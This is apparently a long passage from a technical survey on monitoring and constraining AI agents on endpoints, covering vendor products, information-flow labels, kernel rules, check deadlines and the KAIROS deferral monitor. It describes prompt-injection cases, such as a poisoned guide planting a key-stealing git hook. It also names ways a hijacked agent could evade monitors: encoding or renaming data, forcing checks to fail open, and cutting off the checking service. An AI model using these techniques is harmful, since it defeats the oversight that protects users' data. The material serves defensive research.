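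Defender can find far more agents than it can protect. In October 2026, JC's *Microsoft apresenta nova abordagem para proteger organizações contra riscos de agentes* (2026) reported that Defender's discovery feature covered 60 types of local agent. Appel's guide lists ten agents and applications with runtime protection, six through hooks and four through network inspection. The list includes Claude Desktop only in its coding mode, so if an analyst uses the ordinary mode to sort company files, the security team might be able to find the agent without Defender checking its actions.

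Microsoft has released this Defender protection for Windows, but the malware in the 2025 Nx attack launched AI tools only on Macs and Linux machines. On a protected machine, Defender could have scanned the malware's request as a user prompt and might have caught the early version, which asked for cryptocurrency wallets. The later version was worded more innocently and would have been much harder to catch.

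### What CrowdStrike and SentinelOne offer

Other EDR vendors released agent products in 2026. CrowdStrike introduced Falcon Guardian on 1 September. According to CrowdStrike (2026), the product finds approved and unapproved agents on Windows and macOS, blocks agents that a company hasn't authorised, and traces events from a user's prompt through the tool calls to their effects on the system. It is also meant to detect attacks on agents and harmful behaviour by them. The announcement says the product "will provide" an AI gateway, so the gateway was not yet available.

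A sensor on the laptop can observe scripts and background processes that a remote gateway can't, but nothing on a laptop can observe what an agent does in a provider's cloud. CrowdStrike calls the endpoint "the only enforcement point with complete execution visibility". The word "complete" goes well beyond the public evidence. In the guardscope test, the control that could in principle observe the most missed every tool call. CrowdStrike's product may collect prompts and tool calls well, but the company doesn't explain in its announcement how the product gets them or which agents have to cooperate.

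In October, SentinelOne announced a similar product called Singularity Agentic Detection and Response, which is separate from Uber's ADR. According to Help Net Security's *SentinelOne brings runtime threat detection and response to AI agents*, the company claims the product controls which agents may run and what they can reach, blocks prompt injection and credential theft before the action executes, and can stop one agent while the rest of the work continues. The company also promises that it will flag "intent drift", meaning a gap between what the user asked for and what the agent did.

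That would be very useful if it works, because it addresses the question that EDR and sandboxes leave open. It is also the hardest part to do well, as the misses of Claude Code's classifier showed. SentinelOne says its existing behavioural detection will judge whatever gets past policy. That should help with crude attacks, but the semantic gap will make subtler ones hard to detect. Neither company's announcement includes error rates, so buyers should treat the announcements as descriptions of what the products are meant to do.

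#### Is "agentic endpoint" the right category?

Vendors have begun to call this market "agentic endpoint security". Wermuth's *Agentic Endpoint Security* traces the label's popularity to February 2026, when the security company Palo Alto Networks bought the start-up Koi for about $400 million. Wermuth agrees that agents are a real problem but thinks the label covers only part of the risk. A developer's machine also has code-editor extensions, browser extensions, software packages and MCP servers, and a developer can install a malicious extension without an agent being involved.

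Wermuth works for Safety, which sells a competing product that covers all of these, so the argument serves the company's interests. The argument is still good, because in the Nx attack a malicious package did most of the damage by copying credentials from known locations. A product that checked only agents' actions would have missed that copying.

Wermuth also points out that a company can't install a security sensor on a laptop it doesn't know about, such as a contractor's own machine. The proposed answer is to deploy protection through the device-management software that companies already use. This is easier than asking each developer to install something, but a contractor's laptop that nobody has enrolled won't receive the protection either.

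## How can a policy judge a chain of actions?

Even a check that intercepts every action will miss the status-report leak if it judges each action separately. Sistla and colleagues reduce the task to three commands. The agent uploads `report.txt` to the outside site, copies `servers.csv` over `report.txt`, and uploads `report.txt` again. The two upload commands are identical, but only the second leaks the inventory, and the copy is harmless by itself.

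A policy needs a record of what has already happened to judge all three commands correctly. That record can be a list of past events or a label on each file showing what kind of information has reached it.

### Keeping a list of events

Some agent policies keep no record of earlier actions. Cedar, a rule language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), evaluates each request separately and gives the same answer whatever happened earlier (InfoQ, 2026). This makes its decisions easy to audit, but a Cedar rule that lets the agent post `report.txt` to the site allows the upload both before and after the copy.

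In August 2026 AWS introduced Dogwood, which extends Cedar with conditions on earlier tool calls. A Dogwood rule can require approval before an action or cap an agent's running total. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, an administrator can also run a rule in log-only mode to see its decisions before enforcing them.

Lists of events are less good at following data. Suppose a rule forbids uploading any file that the agent copied from `servers.csv`. If the agent copies the inventory to a temporary file and then copies that file over the report, the rule doesn't match. The administrator needs another rule for two copies and another for three. Data can also move in several ways, such as copying, appending and renaming. With m ways to move it, covering chains of up to k moves takes

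m + m² + … + mᵏ

patterns. Three kinds of move and chains of up to four moves already need 120. A simpler rule could forbid uploading anything written after the agent read the inventory, but that would also block a new report copied from a public template. Dogwood's rules also look back only 24 hours by default. Sistla and colleagues make this comparison to promote their own system, but the arithmetic holds regardless.

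### Labels that move with the data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and carries them along as the data moves. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) formalized the idea mathematically, using an ordering of labels and a way to combine them.

The ordering determines where information may go. Tether, the system that Sistla and colleagues built, has four levels of confidentiality:

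Public ⊑ Internal ⊑ Sensitive ⊑ Secret

Information may move only to a place with the same label or one further right. The join of two labels, written A ⊔ B, is the least restrictive label that covers both. When the labels form a single line, the join is the one further right, so Public ⊔ Sensitive = Sensitive. Labels can also be sets. In one of Denning's examples, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records. A file that combines medical and financial information gets both labels, and its contents may move only to places that have both.

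When a program computes a result from several sources, the result gets the join of their labels. If the program then writes the result to a file with a fixed label, the system must refuse the write unless the label ordering permits it. If the file's label can change, the system raises that label instead.

Denning points out that if each operation respects the ordering, every sequence of operations does too, because the ordering is transitive. If information may flow from A to B and from B to C, it may also flow from A to C. A policy can therefore judge actions one at a time, as long as the labels are up to date.

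In the status-report example, `servers.csv` starts with the label Sensitive and `report.txt` with the label Public. The rule allows a file to be uploaded to the outside site only if its label is Public.

| Step | `servers.csv` afterwards | `report.txt` afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Sensitive | Public | |
| 1. Upload `report.txt` | Sensitive | Public | Allowed, because the report is Public |
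| 2. Copy `servers.csv` over `report.txt` | Sensitive | Sensitive | Allowed, and the report takes the inventory's label |
| 3. Upload `report.txt` again | Sensitive | Sensitive | Refused, because the report is now Sensitive |

If the agent passes the data through a temporary file, that file becomes Sensitive and so does the report, so the same rule blocks the upload. A new report copied from a public template stays Public, so the agent can still post it.

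The agent's context needs a label too. The copy command moves the inventory between files without adding it to the agent's context, but an agent could also read the inventory and retype it into the report. Tether therefore raises the context's label whenever a command's output may contain data from a confidential file. Anything the agent then writes from its context gets the same label.

This can block the user's task. Tether's fuller upload rule tests the context's label as well as the file's. Once the agent has printed the inventory to check a figure, the rule blocks it from posting even an untouched report. Schneider's result predicted this sort of trade-off.

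Labels can record trust as well as secrecy. Tether pairs each confidentiality level with either Trusted or Untrusted. If the company had labelled the outsider's template Untrusted, reading it would have made the agent's context Untrusted. The policy that Sistla and colleagues tested would then have stopped the agent from gaining administrator rights.

### ActPlane's rules in the kernel

Zheng and colleagues designed ActPlane around their survey of 64 projects. Of the 2,116 statements in the projects' instruction files, 64% were rules and the rest were descriptions. Rules that spanned several events, such as running the tests before committing a change, made up 16% of the rules, and 81% of projects had at least one such rule.

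Of the 83% of rules that concerned something observable on the system, about 74% depended on the project or the current task. For rules spanning several events, the figure was 95%. "Run the full test suite" means a different command in each project, and a ban on updating packages without approval depends on what the user has approved. A vendor therefore can't write most of these rules in advance. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the agent write the detailed rules, since it has usually read the project already, and that the kernel enforce them.

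#### How a rule works

A shortened ActPlane rule looks like this:

`kill exec "git" "commit" unless after exec "go" "test" exits 0`

The rule stops the agent from committing unless the tests have passed. The full version also requires the tests to have run since the last change to the code. Each rule has one of three effects. `block` refuses an operation before it happens, `kill` ends the program that attempted it, and `notify` only sends the agent a message. `kill` acts after the operation, so it could be too late if the operation is irreversible.

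The kernel connects events by keeping a set of labels for each program, file and network address. A program that reads a file gets the file's labels and passes them on when it writes to another file or starts another program. If a script reads `.env`, a rule can stop it from connecting to an outside address, however many other scripts the agent used to launch it. This works only for operations that ActPlane monitors, and ActPlane checked just 7 of the 15 actions in the test by Toyoda and colleagues.

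ActPlane groups rules into domains, each of which covers a program and everything that program starts. A new domain inherits all its parent's rules. An agent can add restrictions, such as confining a helper agent to one folder, but it can't remove or weaken an inherited rule. The kernel also rejects indirect attempts to weaken one, such as adding a label that would trigger an exception in the rule.

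Inherited rules therefore still apply if an attacker takes control of the agent. The agent's own rules offer much less protection, because a hijacked agent can write weak ones or none. They mainly help prevent mistakes by an agent that hasn't been hijacked.

#### How well it worked

Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane on 38 rules from the survey, with five recorded runs for each. Two runs obeyed the rule, and the other three broke it directly, through a script, or through a file that looked harmless. An agent continued from each recording, and a language model judged the outcome. A violation counted as resolved if the system intervened and the agent then tried to comply.

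| System | Correct outcomes | Violations resolved, of 114 | Compliant runs wrongly disturbed, of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model reviewing tool calls | 48.4% | 44 | 28 |
| Pattern matching on tool calls | 45.3% | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES, which tracks labels between tool calls | 48.9% | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 53.7% | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 75.8% | 86 | 18 |

ActPlane did better mainly on the scripts and the harmless-looking files. The three systems that work on tool calls detected almost none of the violations in such files. The researchers designed the test to include these indirect routes, so it favours a check in the kernel.

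ActPlane still issued warnings or refusals in nearly a quarter of the compliant runs, which would annoy most developers. Of the 18 errors, 17 happened because the language model that translated the written rules into ActPlane's language had made a rule too broad.

ActPlane detected about three quarters of violations whether or not it explained its refusals, but the agent was much more likely to comply when it was told the reason. It went on to comply after 98% of detections when it received a reason, such as "run npm test first", and after 31% when it received a generic refusal.

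That comparison measures whether the agent changes course, not whether the system is secure. If the kernel blocks an upload, the data stays on the laptop even if the agent never learns why. Explanations also seem to disrupt compliant runs. ActPlane disturbed only one such run without them, perhaps because a mistaken warning does little harm if the agent never receives it.

In a broader test with 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks, an unprotected agent did something unsafe in 106. ActPlane stopped 78 of these (74%), but it also intervened in 16% of the tasks the unprotected agent had completed safely. A model wrote the rules for each task from the task description, which in this benchmark contained the unsafe request. Prompt injections usually arrive later, in material the agent reads, so the model would have less information for writing the rules.

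#### What it costs in time

ActPlane adds a small delay to each operation. These are median times in microseconds when no rule was triggered:

| Operation | Without ActPlane | With 1 rule | With 100 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate a process | 48.94 | 52.06 | 69.33 |
| Start a program | 248.30 | 263.95 | 317.03 |
| Open a file | 0.58 | 1.24 | 13.40 |
| Write to a file | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Open a connection | 0.58 | 0.61 | 3.17 |

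With 100 rules, opening a file takes about 23 times as long, but that adds only 13 millionths of a second. A single model response takes 2 to 10 seconds, which helps explain why agent tasks slowed by only 1.9% overall.

### Tether's disposable copy

It is hard to predict what a shell command will do from its text, but running it to find out may cause the very harm that the policy should prevent. Tether gets around this by running each command on a disposable copy:

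1. It places a temporary layer over the file system. The command can read the real files, but any changes go into the layer.
2. It records the command's system calls, and a local proxy holds each outgoing network request.
3. It translates what it recorded into abstract actions, such as "copy" and "upload".
4. It checks these actions against the policy and the current labels.
5. If the policy allows them, Tether applies the file changes and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards them.

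This is a simple form of deferral, which means holding an action's outside effect until there is enough evidence to release or refuse it.

System calls don't show exactly how a program uses data. To be safe, Tether assumes that if a script reads one file and then writes another, data moved between them.

#### What the proofs cover

Tether's policies are written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Sistla and colleagues proved that, in the policy language, a new permissive rule can't override an existing refusal, the order of the rules doesn't matter, and a refused action leaves the labels unchanged.

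They also proved seven guarantees for the 24-rule policy used in their tests. One is that Secret data never enters the agent's context if none was there at the start. Another is that Sensitive data can reach only local machines and approved services. Both hold for allowed sequences of any length, which testing alone cannot establish.

However, the proofs concern abstract actions, and nobody has proved that Tether translates system calls into those actions correctly. Sistla and colleagues tested the translation with randomly generated chains of file operations. They also had an AI agent attack the system in ten tasks. Its attacks succeeded 40% of the time against an early version, which missed hard links (extra names for the same file). After two rounds of fixes, none succeeded, but a stronger attacker might find other gaps.

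#### Results and scope

On recorded runs from two coding-agent benchmarks, Tether blocked all 344 in-scope attacks. It also blocked 2.3% of harmless runs on MonitoringBenchHonest and 5.0% on LinuxArena. Claude Code's auto mode caught 91.6% of the attacks and blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs across the two benchmarks. Given Tether's policy in writing, auto mode blocked fewer harmless runs (3.5%) but caught slightly fewer attacks (89.2%).

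The 100% figure applies only to runs in which every action took place in the foreground and was of a kind Tether can model. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of runs on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% on LinuxArena require judging what content means, which no formal monitor can do. Another 36.3% of runs on MonitoringBenchHonest and 71.5% on LinuxArena involve background processes or databases. Tether can block these or ask the user about them, but it can't follow data through them. Developers use both constantly, so blocking them would make an agent much less useful.

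The false-positive rates may also be unrealistically low, because the researchers repeatedly revised the policy after trying it on benchmark runs. A company applying Tether to its own work would probably see more false alarms at first.

Of the 74 false positives, 50 were edits to protected system files that the task didn't call for, and 7 were connections to sites not declared for the task. A user might reasonably want to be asked about those. The remaining 17 came from commands like `grep -r`, which searches every file in a folder. Because the search opens confidential files too, Tether treats the agent as having read them even if nothing from them appears in the results.

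Tether is still a prototype. Its tracing is slow, and it can decrypt web traffic only to the researchers' simulated sites. Since most real web traffic is encrypted, Tether would need further work before it could inspect uploads from an ordinary laptop.

### When everything becomes confidential

Labels mostly become stricter, so a long session can end with nearly everything marked confidential. This problem, called label creep, also occurred in a 1969 access-control scheme, where a dictionary became secret if someone consulted it while writing a secret report.

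Language models make label creep worse because anything in the context might influence any part of the output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls tracking labels through a model an open problem. For now, the safe assumption is that the output carries every label in the input. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) warns that the context's label can then quickly become too restrictive. It describes a remedy in which one model plans the actions without reading untrusted data, and a second, isolated model reads that data.

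Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated teams of agents to find out how much dividing the work can help. They spread tasks of 20 tool calls across a team, marked some calls as confidential and counted how many calls ended up with a confidential label. Fewer did when agents could communicate directly than when they sent everything through a coordinator, because agents that relay data pick up its labels. Using larger teams and giving all the confidential tools to a few agents also lowered the count.

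No arrangement stopped labels from spreading, though, which suggests that a company can't solve label creep by rearranging its agents. Larger teams also needed more connections, which the company would have to monitor. The results are weak evidence of how many real tasks would fail, because the simulation used no language model and a confidential label doesn't always lead to a refusal.

Zheng and colleagues suggest starting a new program, which begins without the accumulated labels. That may work for ordinary programs, but it doesn't remove anything from the model's context.

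Label trackers can also miss real flows. In tests reported in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), FIDES missed 23 of 40 cases of what Denning calls implicit flow, in which information influences a decision without being copied. For example, if an agent posts "all servers healthy" only when the inventory lists no faults, the post reveals that the inventory lists none without copying any of its text. FIDES also wrongly flagged 94 of 140 cases in which no data had flowed. The paper's own tracker, NeuroTaint, missed 3 of the 40 implicit flows and wrongly flagged only one of the 140 cases, but it wrongly flagged all 14 cases in a set with several sources on overlapping topics.

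Some labels therefore have to be removed later, which is called declassification. ActPlane's language lets a rule's author name a program that may remove a label. In the status-report task, the company could supply a small program that compares the report's figures with the inventory and prints only "match" or "no match". If the company trusted that program to remove the label, the agent could check its figures and still post the report. A hijacked agent might run the program repeatedly to guess the inventory's contents, so the company would also have to limit how often the program runs. Using such a program seems more practical than asking a person to approve every release, but someone has to anticipate that the agent will need the check.

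### Harm that labels can't detect

An agent can do harm without moving data anywhere it shouldn't go. It could post a report full of wrong figures, or put a serious bug into a file it has permission to edit. The labels would be correct in both cases, so neither ActPlane nor Tether would detect a violation.

Sistla and colleagues suggest pairing Tether with a language-model classifier for such cases. The pairing makes sense because the classifier can judge meaning, while the label checks don't depend on the classifier being right. But the combined system offers no guarantee for anything the classifier decides.

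### Who can write the rules?

Writing good security policies has always been slow. Sistla and colleagues note that practical policies for SELinux, a Linux access-control system, took about five years to develop. Language models could speed this up considerably. Zheng and colleagues had a coding agent translate all 607 surveyed rules that ActPlane can enforce, which took 34 minutes and cost about three cents per rule. Every translation compiled, but a rule can compile and still be too broad or too narrow. They then showed the translator its mistakes on the 28 violations ActPlane had failed to resolve, and one round of revision fixed 26. The revision was tested on the same runs that had exposed the mistakes, so new runs might expose others.

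Proofs can catch some errors in a policy. An administrator states a guarantee, and a language model looks for either a proof that Lean can check or a sequence of actions that breaks the guarantee. The proofs don't help if the administrator states the wrong guarantee or forgets to label a file. In the policy that Sistla and colleagues published, any file that matches no labelling pattern counts as Public and Trusted. If nobody had labelled `servers.csv`, Tether would have allowed all three commands, and the proofs would still have been valid.

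Credentials are fairly easy to label because they are usually in files with standard names. Business documents are harder because a laptop may hold thousands of them, and often only the people who work with a document know whether it is confidential. A stricter default would protect files that nobody labeled, but it would also make label creep worse.

The knowledge a policy needs is usually spread across several people. A security team knows that the inventory must not leave the company, the developers know how to run their tests, and the user knows what today's task requires. ActPlane's domains suit this division fairly well, because the company can load its rules first and the agent can add the project's details. They don't help when the user has a good reason for an exception to a company rule. The agent can't grant one, and shouldn't be able to, so the user has to find someone who can.

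## How fast must a check be, and what if it cannot decide in time?

An employee who asks for an exception to a company rule may wait a day for an answer, while a program that tries to open a file usually waits less than a millionth of a second. A check on an agent's actions has to fall somewhere between the two, and the time available limits how much judgement can go into each decision.

A check works at endpoint speed if it decides before the action takes effect and keeps up with the rate at which the device produces events.

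Meeting the first condition depends more on when the check acts than on how fast it is. ActPlane's `kill` rules are fast. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, starting a forbidden program and reporting the violation took about 176 microseconds (millionths of a second). But these rules act after the operation, and a file write takes about a quarter of a microsecond. A much slower check protects the file better if it holds the write until it has decided.

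A check that takes t seconds and handles one event at a time can process at most 1/t events a second. That is 500 events a second if each check takes 2 milliseconds, and 0.5 a second if each takes 2 seconds.

### A time budget for one task

Suppose a coding task takes 30 tool calls, close to the average of 28.5 in the benchmark Li and colleagues built for Uber's ADR. It also takes 30 model turns of 5 seconds each, or 150 seconds in all. The commands build and test a program, making 20,000 system calls that a policy might cover, such as those that open files. The 20,000 is invented, and a large build could make far more.

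| Who or what decides | Time per decision | All 20,000 system calls | All 30 tool calls | 3 doubtful actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel rules | 13 microseconds | 0.26 seconds | under 1 millisecond | under 1 millisecond |
| Monitor at the edge of a virtual machine | 1.9 milliseconds | 38 seconds | 0.06 seconds | 0.006 seconds |
| Language model, quick look | 2.3 seconds | 13 hours | 69 seconds | 7 seconds |
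| Language model, full investigation | 29.7 seconds | 7 days | 15 minutes | 89 seconds |
| Person | 2 minutes | 28 days | 1 hour | 6 minutes |

The kernel figure is roughly the time that 100 ActPlane rules add to opening a file. The monitor is KAIROS, by Hempel and colleagues, and the two model times come from ADR. ADR judges a whole session at once, so a model that judged a single action might be faster. The two minutes for a person is a guess that includes the time to notice the request and understand it.

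Kernel rules can check everything without a delay the user would notice. The monitor would add about a quarter to the model's 150 seconds if every system call went through it, but KAIROS checks only the project folder and the network, so the actual delay should be shorter. A quick model check of every tool call adds almost half to the model's time, which some users would accept for risky work. At ADR's price of 1.7 cents per quick check, 30 tool calls cost about 50 cents and 20,000 system calls cost $340. A person can decide at most a handful of cases per task.

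The natural design is therefore to let fast rules decide nearly every case and send the rest to a model or a person. Something has to hold the action while the model or person decides.

### How operating systems hold an action

Security products on Macs can hold an action through an Apple interface called Endpoint Security. Kevin Elliott, an Apple engineer, describes the sequence in *Endpoint Security Framework deadline*. In outline:

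1. A program makes a system call, for example to open a file.
2. The kernel pauses the call, sets a deadline and sends the security product an event.
3. The product receives the event, decides and sends back its answer.
4. The kernel receives the answer and completes the call or refuses it.

The deadline is often about 15 seconds, but it covers the whole pause, including the time the event waits for delivery. Elliott was replying to a developer whose product macOS had shut down after 5 or 6 seconds of work. The other 10 seconds or so had probably passed before the product received the event.

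In a second exchange, *EndPointSecurity system extension crashing due to deadline*, Elliott advises products to answer within 100 milliseconds. The deadline is much longer than that because a heavily loaded machine may be slow to run the product at all. For some system components, though, the deadline is much shorter than 15 seconds.

Even a 100-millisecond check is slow if it runs on every event. The average number of calls on hold equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average wait. If the programs on a busy laptop together open 1,000 files a second and each check takes 0.1 seconds, about 100 calls are on hold at any moment. The developer in that second exchange had a crash report showing that 64 of the product's threads (parts of a program that run side by side) were blocked at once.

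Elliott also tells developers not to read files or use the network while answering an event, because an attacker on the machine can slow those operations until the system shuts the product down. Another reply in the first exchange is more lenient and suggests moving such work to a separate thread. Either way, a 2.3-second call to a cloud model is far outside the guideline.

Products can save time by reusing verdicts. Apple's *es_respond_auth_result(_:_:_:_:)*, the function that sends a verdict, has an option to cache it. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about reusing earlier checks applies here too, because an agent may open a file, read a poisoned web page, and then open the file again.

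#### What happens at the deadline

Apple's *deadline* states that if a product misses a deadline, macOS may terminate or restart it, and may refuse to let it reconnect after repeated misses. The page does not cover what happens to the paused action. A developer's post on Apple's *Endpoint Security* forum page cites a 2020 talk in which Apple explained that the system allows an action when no product has subscribed to that type of event. So if an attacker gets the only security product shut down, later actions may go through unchecked.

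macOS 27 gives products a choice. Termination is still the default, but a product can now have the kernel allow or deny the action when time runs out. Apple's *es_set_deadline_miss_mode(_:_:)* adds that events can also go missing because the product's queue is full. The kernel normally allows those actions, but denies them if the product has chosen to fail closed.

An Apple security engineer explains in *New EndpointSecurity helper functions* that deadlines exist to break deadlocks and protect critical system services. A product that controls only the programs it started itself can't block those services, so macOS 27 lets it set longer deadlines. The engineer expects these to be used mainly to let a person approve an agent's operations. But the agent's command stays frozen until the person decides, and a website at the other end of a connection may time out first.

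#### Linux and Windows

Linux has a comparable interface called fanotify. According to the *fanotify(7)* manual page, the kernel keeps a permission request until the security program answers it or closes its connection to fanotify. The page describes no deadline. It lists permission requests for opening, reading and executing files, but only notifications for deleting them, so a product can't use fanotify to hold a deletion.

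A security check that waits without a deadline can freeze a machine. In a case Red Hat analysed, a security program needed a file on a network drive before it could answer a request. To fetch the file, the kernel had to start a helper program, but starting the helper required permission from the same security program, so each waited for the other. Szeredi (2025, *fanotify*) added a watchdog to Linux because antivirus software kept causing deadlocks like this one. The watchdog is off by default, and when a request has waited too long, it prints a warning but leaves the request waiting.

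On Windows, a driver that filters file operations can send a question to an ordinary program and wait for a reply. Microsoft's *FltSendMessage function (fltkernel.h)* lets the driver's developer set a time limit or wait indefinitely. If the time runs out, the function returns a code that Windows classes as a success, so a developer who checks only for errors could mistake a timeout for a reply.

### Failing open or failing closed

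If a check can't decide in time, it can fail open by allowing the action or fail closed by refusing it. Failing open keeps the device working, which matters a great deal when a system service is opening a file it needs. The CrowdStrike outage had a different cause, but it showed how much harm security software can do by stopping ordinary work. However, if a check fails open, an attacker may be able to overload it to get a harmful action allowed.

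A rough calculation helps with the choice. Let p be the probability that an undecided action is harmful, H the cost of allowing a harmful one and D the cost of refusing a harmless one. Refusing is better when pH > (1 − p)D, which rearranges to

p > D / (D + H).

Suppose that refusing a harmless upload delays the user by five minutes and a leak does as much harm as 5,000 minutes of delay. Then refusing is better if more than about one undecided upload in 1,000 is harmful. For a file that the login screen needs, D, the harm from a wrong refusal, is so large that allowing access is better. An attacker who can cause timeouts raises p, the share of undecided uploads that are harmful, so the share of harmful uploads among all uploads is too low an estimate of p.

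This favours failing closed for an agent's uploads, messages and deletions, because a refusal usually only delays the task. Failing open is more reasonable for the rest of the system, so a single setting for the whole device would be wrong for one of the two.

### KAIROS and the third option

KAIROS, a system by Hempel and colleagues, avoids some of these choices by letting the agent continue while its action waits. It can release an action's effect, refuse it or defer it. The agent runs in a small virtual machine, and its file changes and network requests must pass through a monitor outside that machine. They reach the monitor in the same form whether they come from a tool call or a script.

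The monitor applies a written policy in three steps:

1. If a rule forbids the effect, the monitor refuses it.
2. It checks whether the values that steer the effect, such as a recipient or a web address, came from a trusted source. An email summary may quote a stranger's email, but the address it goes to must not come from the stranger.
3. It checks whether the data in the effect may go to that destination.

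If the effect passes the second and third steps, the monitor releases it at once. If it fails either, the monitor defers it.

The pre-commit hook in Hempel and colleagues' example shows how deferring a decision can help. The instruction to install the hook came from a web guide that the policy classes as untrusted, so the monitor defers the write. It puts the hook in a temporary layer over the project folder, and the agent carries on as if it had saved the file. When the agent later commits a change, the hook runs and tries to send the user's private key to an outside address. The policy blocks that request, and the hook is now easy to judge. Tether, with its disposable copy, has to decide on each command before the next one starts, so it would have to judge the hook before anything ran it.

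#### Which effects can wait

File changes are the easiest to defer, because the monitor can apply the temporary layer to the real folder later or throw it away.

A request that changes something elsewhere, such as posting a comment, can wait if the agent only needs to know that the request succeeded. The monitor holds the request and gives the agent a stand-in reply. This works badly if the agent's next step needs something from the real reply, such as the number of a new support ticket.

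If the agent needs the actual response to a request, most often when fetching a web page, the request can't be put off. Even a request that looks harmless can contain a password in its web address, so KAIROS decides on any doubtful ones before sending them. It doesn't hold the agent's replies to the user, and treats harm from their text as outside its scope.

Even effects that can be deferred can't wait indefinitely. The KAIROS prototype keeps only one group of deferred effects open at a time. If the agent takes another action whose effects must be held, KAIROS has to decide on the first group immediately, perhaps before the useful evidence has appeared. If it refuses an effect, it also has to tell the agent. Otherwise, after KAIROS discards a file, for example, the agent would continue as if the file existed.

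#### Who settles the deferred cases

Hempel and colleagues call the decision-maker for deferred effects the oracle. It can be a person or another program, but in their tests it was a separate language model with no tools. The oracle receives the user's request, the policy, the record of the agent's actions and the text behind the doubtful values. KAIROS describes where each value came from in plain words, because a model tends to read the label "untrusted" as a verdict.

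The oracle can release an effect that the policy deferred, but it can't overturn a refusal. A company can therefore put its firmest prohibitions in the policy, where no persuasive text can affect them.

Suspicious material can still fool the oracle, which has to read it. Claude Code's auto mode avoids this by withholding tool results from its classifier, but the classifier then has less evidence. If KAIROS had done the same, its oracle could not have compared the hook with the guide that recommended it. Neither choice is clearly better, but the firm limit on the oracle's authority makes the KAIROS approach easier to justify.

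#### Results

The main test used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 cases in which an attacker has planted instructions. The agent and the oracle both ran on GPT-4.1.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Progent (rules for tool calls) | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL (plan fixed in advance) | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
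| KAIROS | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |

The strict monitor mentioned earlier, which completed only 42.7% of harmless tasks, was KAIROS with every deferral turned into a refusal. Full KAIROS, which lets a model (the oracle) settle the deferred cases, made the agent roughly twice as useful, with about the same attack success rate. In the harmless runs, the policy released 83% of effects without consulting the oracle, and the oracle wrongly refused only one.

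Open-ended tasks were harder. On AgentDyn, where the agent has to work out its plan as it goes, KAIROS cut successful attacks from 37.8% to 1.7%, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 55.5% to 37.1%. Tasks kept 90% of their usefulness when they continued past one deferred effect, and 62% when they continued past two or more. A long working session could involve many more than two deferred effects.

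On AutoDojo, an attacker rewrote each injection over six rounds to get past the defence, and 8.8% succeeded, compared with 52.4% against an undefended agent. The successful injections exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, so the oracle treated the document's instructions as the user's. An attacker who knew how the oracle worked would probably do better.

These results are strong, but they leave parts of KAIROS untested. The benchmarks simulate their tools, so the researchers connected KAIROS through an adapter that gave it tool names and arguments. The real monitor receives only file operations and requests, which contain less information. None of the benchmarks includes an attack made of individually legitimate steps, like the hook example. The strict version removed both deferral and the oracle, so the comparison doesn't establish whether waiting for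 evidence is better than consulting a model immediately.

Hempel and colleagues measured the delays in separate tests on the virtual machine. They created, wrote, saved, read and deleted small files in three rounds of 200 and found an average delay of about 1.9 milliseconds per operation. The network proxy added about 1.2 milliseconds per request across 50 permitted requests. Neither figure includes calls to the oracle, which increased the number of tokens processed by 17.7% in harmless runs and 33.6% under attack.

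#### Data in disguise

KAIROS can't follow data through the model, so it compares text at the boundary. If words from a confidential file turn up in an upload, it defers the upload. In the status-report task, it should detect the pasted inventory. It might also defer a harmless report that shares a few words with the inventory. The oracle can release that report, whereas Tether's label on the agent's context would block it.

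The comparison assumes that the agent doesn't deliberately disguise data. If a hijacked agent encoded the inventory before uploading it, KAIROS would find no match and might release it. The agent could also evade the check by renaming `servers.csv` before reading it, because KAIROS attaches confidentiality to the file's location. Even without bad intent, an ordinary upload tool that compresses files could prevent a match.

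A missed match is less serious when KAIROS is checking whether a value can be trusted. If the agent rewords a trusted address, KAIROS fails to recognise it and defers the request, which causes a delay but leaks nothing.

### When the device is offline

A check that relies on a cloud model stops working when the connection drops. An agent that uses a cloud model also stops choosing new actions, but commands it has already started keep running. An agent whose model runs on the laptop can keep working as usual.

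A delayed check is less of a problem when the whole device is offline, because nothing can leave the laptop and the agent's file changes can stay in a temporary layer until the connection returns. KAIROS doesn't currently hold changes this way. It treats a failed call to the oracle as a refusal, which is safe but could lose an afternoon's work.

Losing contact with only the checking service is more dangerous than losing the whole internet connection, because uploads remain possible. An attacker with some control of the machine might cause this by blocking the service's address. In this case, the check should refuse doubtful uploads and leave the file changes waiting.

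Some checks work offline, including kernel rules and a simple filter that Uber added to its agents. The filter looks for the typical patterns and randomness of passwords and keys. Li and colleagues report that 206 of the 212 strings it flagged were real credentials. They also found that such filters fail when the decision depends on what a tool does or why the agent is using it.

A small model on the laptop could handle some of those cases. Hempel and colleagues tried oracles with 9, 27 and 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With the smallest, at most 1.4% of attacks succeeded, about as few as with the larger ones. But two of the three agents they tried completed fewer harmless tasks with it. One completed 81.2% instead of 93.8%, and the other 68.8% instead of 81.2%. Hempel and colleagues didn't measure how quickly any of the oracles would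 answer on an ordinary laptop.

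## What are operating systems adding for agents?

Gateways, hooks and kernel rules are added to an operating system that still treats an agent as the user running it. Operating system makers can change that more directly, because they decide what an account is and what programs running under it can access. Microsoft began doing this in Windows in October 2025, first with separate accounts for agents and later with containers, which are sandboxes whose limits the agent can't change.

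### Why an agent needs its own identity

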